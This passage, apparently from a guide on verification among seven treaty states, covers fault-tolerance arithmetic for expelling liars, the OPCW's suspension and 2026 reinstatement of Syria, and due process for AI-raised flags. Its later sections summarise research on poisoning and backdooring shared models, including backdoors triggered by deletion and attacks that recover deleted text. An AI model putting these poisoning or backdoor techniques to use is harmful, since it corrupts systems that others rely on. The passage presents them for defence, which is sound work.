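| F and G both expelled | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The group could already guarantee agreement before expelling anyone, so correctly expelling G brings only a modest gain. The group could then lose two more honest members and remain safe, because it would have four members with one liar. As before, it could not cope with another member turning dishonest. Mistakenly expelling E would destroy the guarantee of agreement.

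Expulsion requires strong proof when a mistake would do much more harm than a correct decision would do good. If p is the probability that the accused is guilty, expulsion is worthwhile only when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, where gain is the benefit of expelling a liar and loss is the harm of expelling an honest member. This means that p must exceed loss/(gain + loss). If the loss is nine times the gain, the members need to be more than 90 per cent sure. If two of seven members are liars, and a test flags 95 per cent of liars and 5 per cent of honest members, a flagged member is guilty with a probability of 88 per cent, which is just short of the threshold. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags the member, the probability rises to 99 per cent.

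Larger groups can tolerate more mistaken expulsions. A group's margin, n − (3f + 1), is the number of honest members it can lose without breaking the limit. Expelling a liar raises the margin by two, and expelling an honest member lowers it by one. The margin is zero for seven states with two liars but 39 for 100 sensors with 20 liars, so an operator could reasonably switch off a suspicious sensor on much weaker evidence than a treaty body would need to expel a state. With signatures and a reliable clock, seven states can tolerate three liars, so expelling E by mistake would be harmless if only F and G were lying. If there were three liars, expelling E would leave three among six members, which is too many.

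Reducing a member's voting weight leaves more room for error than expulsion. If the group weights its votes and halves E's weight by mistake, F and G hold 2 of a total of 6.5, or 31 per cent, which is still under a third. Halving the weight of two honest members would bring the liars' share to exactly one third. Suspending a member's vote has the same effect on the voting arithmetic as expulsion, but the group keeps the member's data and access.

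### What a liar gains by accusing others

F and G raise their share from two in seven to two in six by getting E expelled, without recruiting anyone. In the group of 100, the dishonest members would need to get 40 honest members expelled, or corrupt 14, to break the limit. Recruiting a member has more effect than expelling one, but an accusation may require no resources.

A member can benefit from accusing another even if the accused stays in the group. Suppose A, E and G are the only witnesses at a site, and the rules quarantine a member's data as soon as anyone accuses it. G can then accuse E, leaving only A to contradict G's data. Automatic responses should therefore depend on evidence that others can check, such as two contradictory messages signed by the accused member.

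The voting rule can also make expulsion hard to abuse. Suppose the accused does not vote and expulsion takes five of the other six votes. F and G would then need to persuade three of the four remaining honest states to expel E. The five honest states could still expel G without F's help, but only if all five voted for it.

After expelling E, the members could lower their quorum for other decisions to four, which the formula allows if they believe that one liar remains among the six. But if the expulsion was a mistake, two groups of four could overlap only in F and G, who could vote both ways and produce contradictory rulings. Keeping the quorum at five prevents this, though F and G could then block decisions by staying silent. If the expulsion was correct, the five honest states can still reach five votes, as long as they all vote.

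### Losing sight of the member under suspicion

G supplies information and is also one of the states being examined. If the other members expel it, its sensors stop sending data, and inspectors probably lose access to its laboratories and any sealed meters there. G may also consider itself no longer bound by the agreement. Expulsion could therefore make it easier for G to do the prohibited research.

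Removing member G also makes other states harder to monitor. If G runs one of three sensors near B's laboratory, its departure leaves two, and if those disagree, the remaining members have no third reading to help them tell which is false. Even false data from G has some value, because G has to keep it consistent with readings it does not control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out expulsion. Under *Article VIII*, a state that has joined the treaty "shall not be deprived of its membership" in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The OPCW can restrict or suspend a member's rights, and in 2021 it did so for the first time since its founding in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

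### Syria's suspension, 2021–2026

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW has said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In April 2020, OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The three attacks affected at least 106 people.

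The OPCW's Executive Council responded in July 2020 by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons connected with the attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of these. On 21 April 2021, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, suspended three of Syria's rights. As set out in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in any of the organisation's bodies. All its obligations continued. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, as Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

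The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Of the states that voted for or against, 85 per cent were in favour, well above the required two thirds. If abstentions had counted, the figure would have been 64 per cent and the motion would have failed. A group that writes its own rules should decide beforehand whether abstentions count, since abstaining is the easiest course for a state that doesn't want to offend either side.

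The decision rested on two points. The first was that Syria had used chemical weapons, which the investigators had reasonable grounds to believe but were not certain of. The second was that Syria had missed the Council's deadline, which is the treaty's condition for suspension and was much easier to establish. The seven states could copy this approach. Proving that G lied about its fermenter may be impossible, but the group can ask G to open the laboratory by a certain date and see whether it does.

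The suspension did not make Syria's government cooperate. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, and the Executive Council later referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Cooperation began only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. Because Syria was still a member with the same obligations, the new government did not have to negotiate to rejoin the treaty. OPCW teams began visiting declared and suspected sites in March 2025, took samples and interviewed former experts. In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had left out.

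The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, acting on a proposal with 67 sponsors, according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). OPCW teams have continued their work and in August verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

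### Answering a concern raised by an AI system

The Syrian case began with human investigators. When an AI model raises the suspicion, the accused may not know what it has to answer. For the proposed system under the Biological Weapons Convention, Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgements, and that the model's output should come with its caveats stated. It suggests a procedure with four stages, which might work like this for G:

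1. Notice. The group tells G that the model has flagged its laboratory.
2. Reasons. G learns that the laboratory's electricity use tripled in June, while its reports described an idle building.
3. Written reply. G has a fixed period to explain, for example by showing that it was testing a new cooling system.
4. Consultation. If doubts remain, the states discuss them under Article V of the convention, which already provides for such consultations.

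The reasons should include who supplied the data. If the flag is based on a reading from F's sensor, an innocent state can point to other sensors that contradict it. Without knowing the source, it could not expose a false accusation. The group does not have to reveal how the model weighs the readings, since knowing this might help a real violator avoid the next flag.

Notice also gives a guilty state time to remove evidence. According to the article, laboratories can quickly remove the traces of biological work. The members should therefore obtain G's signed log hashes and preserve the relevant sensor records before they send the notice.

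Acting quickly can conflict with treating the accused member fairly. The OPCW suspended Syria nine months after the Council's request and four years after the attacks. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Daley warns that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning", and therefore calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection. The seven states could quarantine suspicious data on the day it is flagged, because that step is easy to reverse, and wait for G's reply before restricting its vote.

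### Deciding in advance what counts as a significant breach

Daley also wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be, because technical evidence alone cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

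If the seven states postpone that judgement until the model flags G, they will know whom each answer favours. G's allies will dismiss a two-day discrepancy that its rivals call decisive. Before any accusation, each state might end up as the accused or the accuser, so it has a reason to prefer a fair rule. Penalties known in advance also deter cheating better than penalties negotiated afterwards.

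A precise threshold does have a drawback, because G can stay just below it. If a breach means under-reporting a run by more than two days, G can under-report every run by two. The rule should therefore limit total under-reporting over a year as well as under-reporting of a single run. The rule will also need revision as technology changes. Daley makes this point about the computing power used in training, which becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as training methods improve.

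### What remains in the trained model

Suspending or expelling G does not change what the shared model learned from G's records. Researchers call removing the influence of particular training data "machine unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that this term covers two tasks. "Untraining" aims to produce the model that would have resulted without certain records. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, aims to remove a whole behaviour, including what the model learned about it from records that nobody has listed.

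If F and G both labelled night runs "permitted", untraining G's records leaves F's in place, so the model may still make the same mistake. It will also still recognise ordinary vaccine production, because honest states supplied examples of that too.

The surest way to untrain a model is to discard it and train a new one without G's records. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) treats retraining on clean data as the gold standard, though it describes this as expensive and often impractical. Retraining a small model that classifies sensor readings may cost little. If the states instead fine-tune a large language model, they can keep a copy from before any member's data was added and repeat only the fine-tuning.

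Retraining works only if the remaining records are clean. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data was manipulated. Retraining without 80 per cent of the manipulated records did not remove the harm. In a pool of 100,000 records, that would mean finding 800 false ones and missing 200. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise note in *Potion* that retraining on unidentified poisoned records puts the backdoor into the new model. Knowing who supplied each record helps a great deal, because the group can drop everything from G without deciding which records are false, but records from an accomplice the group hasn't found would remain.

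The members can also prepare for a removal before they begin training. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) describes a method called SISA, which trains a separate model on each part of the data, much like the voting method for a common pool. To delete a record, the group then retrains only the model that learned from it. If each part contains one state's records, the group can drop G's model and retrain nothing. But this also removes much of what the system had learned about G's laboratories, which are now the ones the group most needs to assess.

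### The limits of approximate deletion

Approximate methods adjust the existing model to resemble a retrained one, using much less computation. Their results against poisoning are mixed. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such methods are not "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied significantly with the type of attack and its setting, even though the tests assumed that the model's owner had identified all the poisoned data. One method lost accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to delete rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

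*Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In an image test, the paper's own method cut a backdoor's success rate from more than 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, the same as after retraining. Simple fine-tuning left the rate at about 18 per cent, and two other methods left it at about 35 and 60 per cent. A good method can therefore match retraining in a particular test, but the members would not know how far the success rate had fallen in their own system, because they don't know G's cue.

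Deletion can also fail to protect confidential records. An expelled state may demand that the others remove its data from the model. The attack in *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text by comparing a language model before and after the deletion. With access to the models' internals, it recovered 51 per cent of the deleted samples exactly after one approximate deletion method, compared with 5 per cent after full retraining.

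A dishonest member can also prepare for deletion. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that a contributor can choose data that makes later deletion slow and compute-intensive. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays hidden until someone deletes some of the planted records. Fully retraining the model without those records also activates it. The group should therefore delete all of G's records rather than let G choose which ones to delete. The backdoor may still activate if F supplied the rest of the planted data, so the members need to test the new model as thoroughly as the old one. They should also run the new model on past readings, because any case where the old model cleared G and the new one does not is a lead for inspectors.

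### Rules for readmission

Under the 2021 decision on Syria, the country would regain its rights only once the Director-General reported that it had completed all the required measures. Syria never met this condition. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW's staff had raised were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. The Conference had already changed the procedure in November 2025. Its decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), let the Council decide in the light of "any progress made" and states that it sets no precedent.

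The strict condition was clear, but it would have kept a cooperative government without a vote because of what its predecessor had hidden. The flexible one let the OPCW reward cooperation, though a group could also use such discretion to readmit a powerful liar. A staged return partly avoids both problems. The seven states could write a condition for each stage into the original decision and have someone other than G check whether it has been met.

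G would be allowed to submit data again before it regained its vote. Its new records would start in quarantine while inspectors compared a random sample of them with trusted reference data. If 59 randomly chosen reports all proved true, the group could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports from that period were false. But G could report honestly during probation and lie afterwards, so the sealed sensors and random audits should continue after it regains its vote. G should return under its old name, with its old record. Its earlier training data should stay out of the pool unless someone has checked it.

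For agreement, readmitting a liar by mistake is less dangerous than expelling an honest member. If F and G are both still lying when G returns, the group has two liars among seven members, which it can tolerate. But if the group has lost an honest state in the meantime, readmitting G would take it from one liar among five members to two among six, which it cannot tolerate. A smaller group therefore needs stronger evidence before it restores a member's vote.

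A state that the group expelled by mistake should not have to go through these stages. If new evidence clears E, the others should restore its vote and its records at once, which also brings the liars back below one third. Members that made the false accusation should face the same four responses, but only if there is proof that they lied. If every mistaken accusation carried a penalty, honest states would hesitate to report what their sensors showed.
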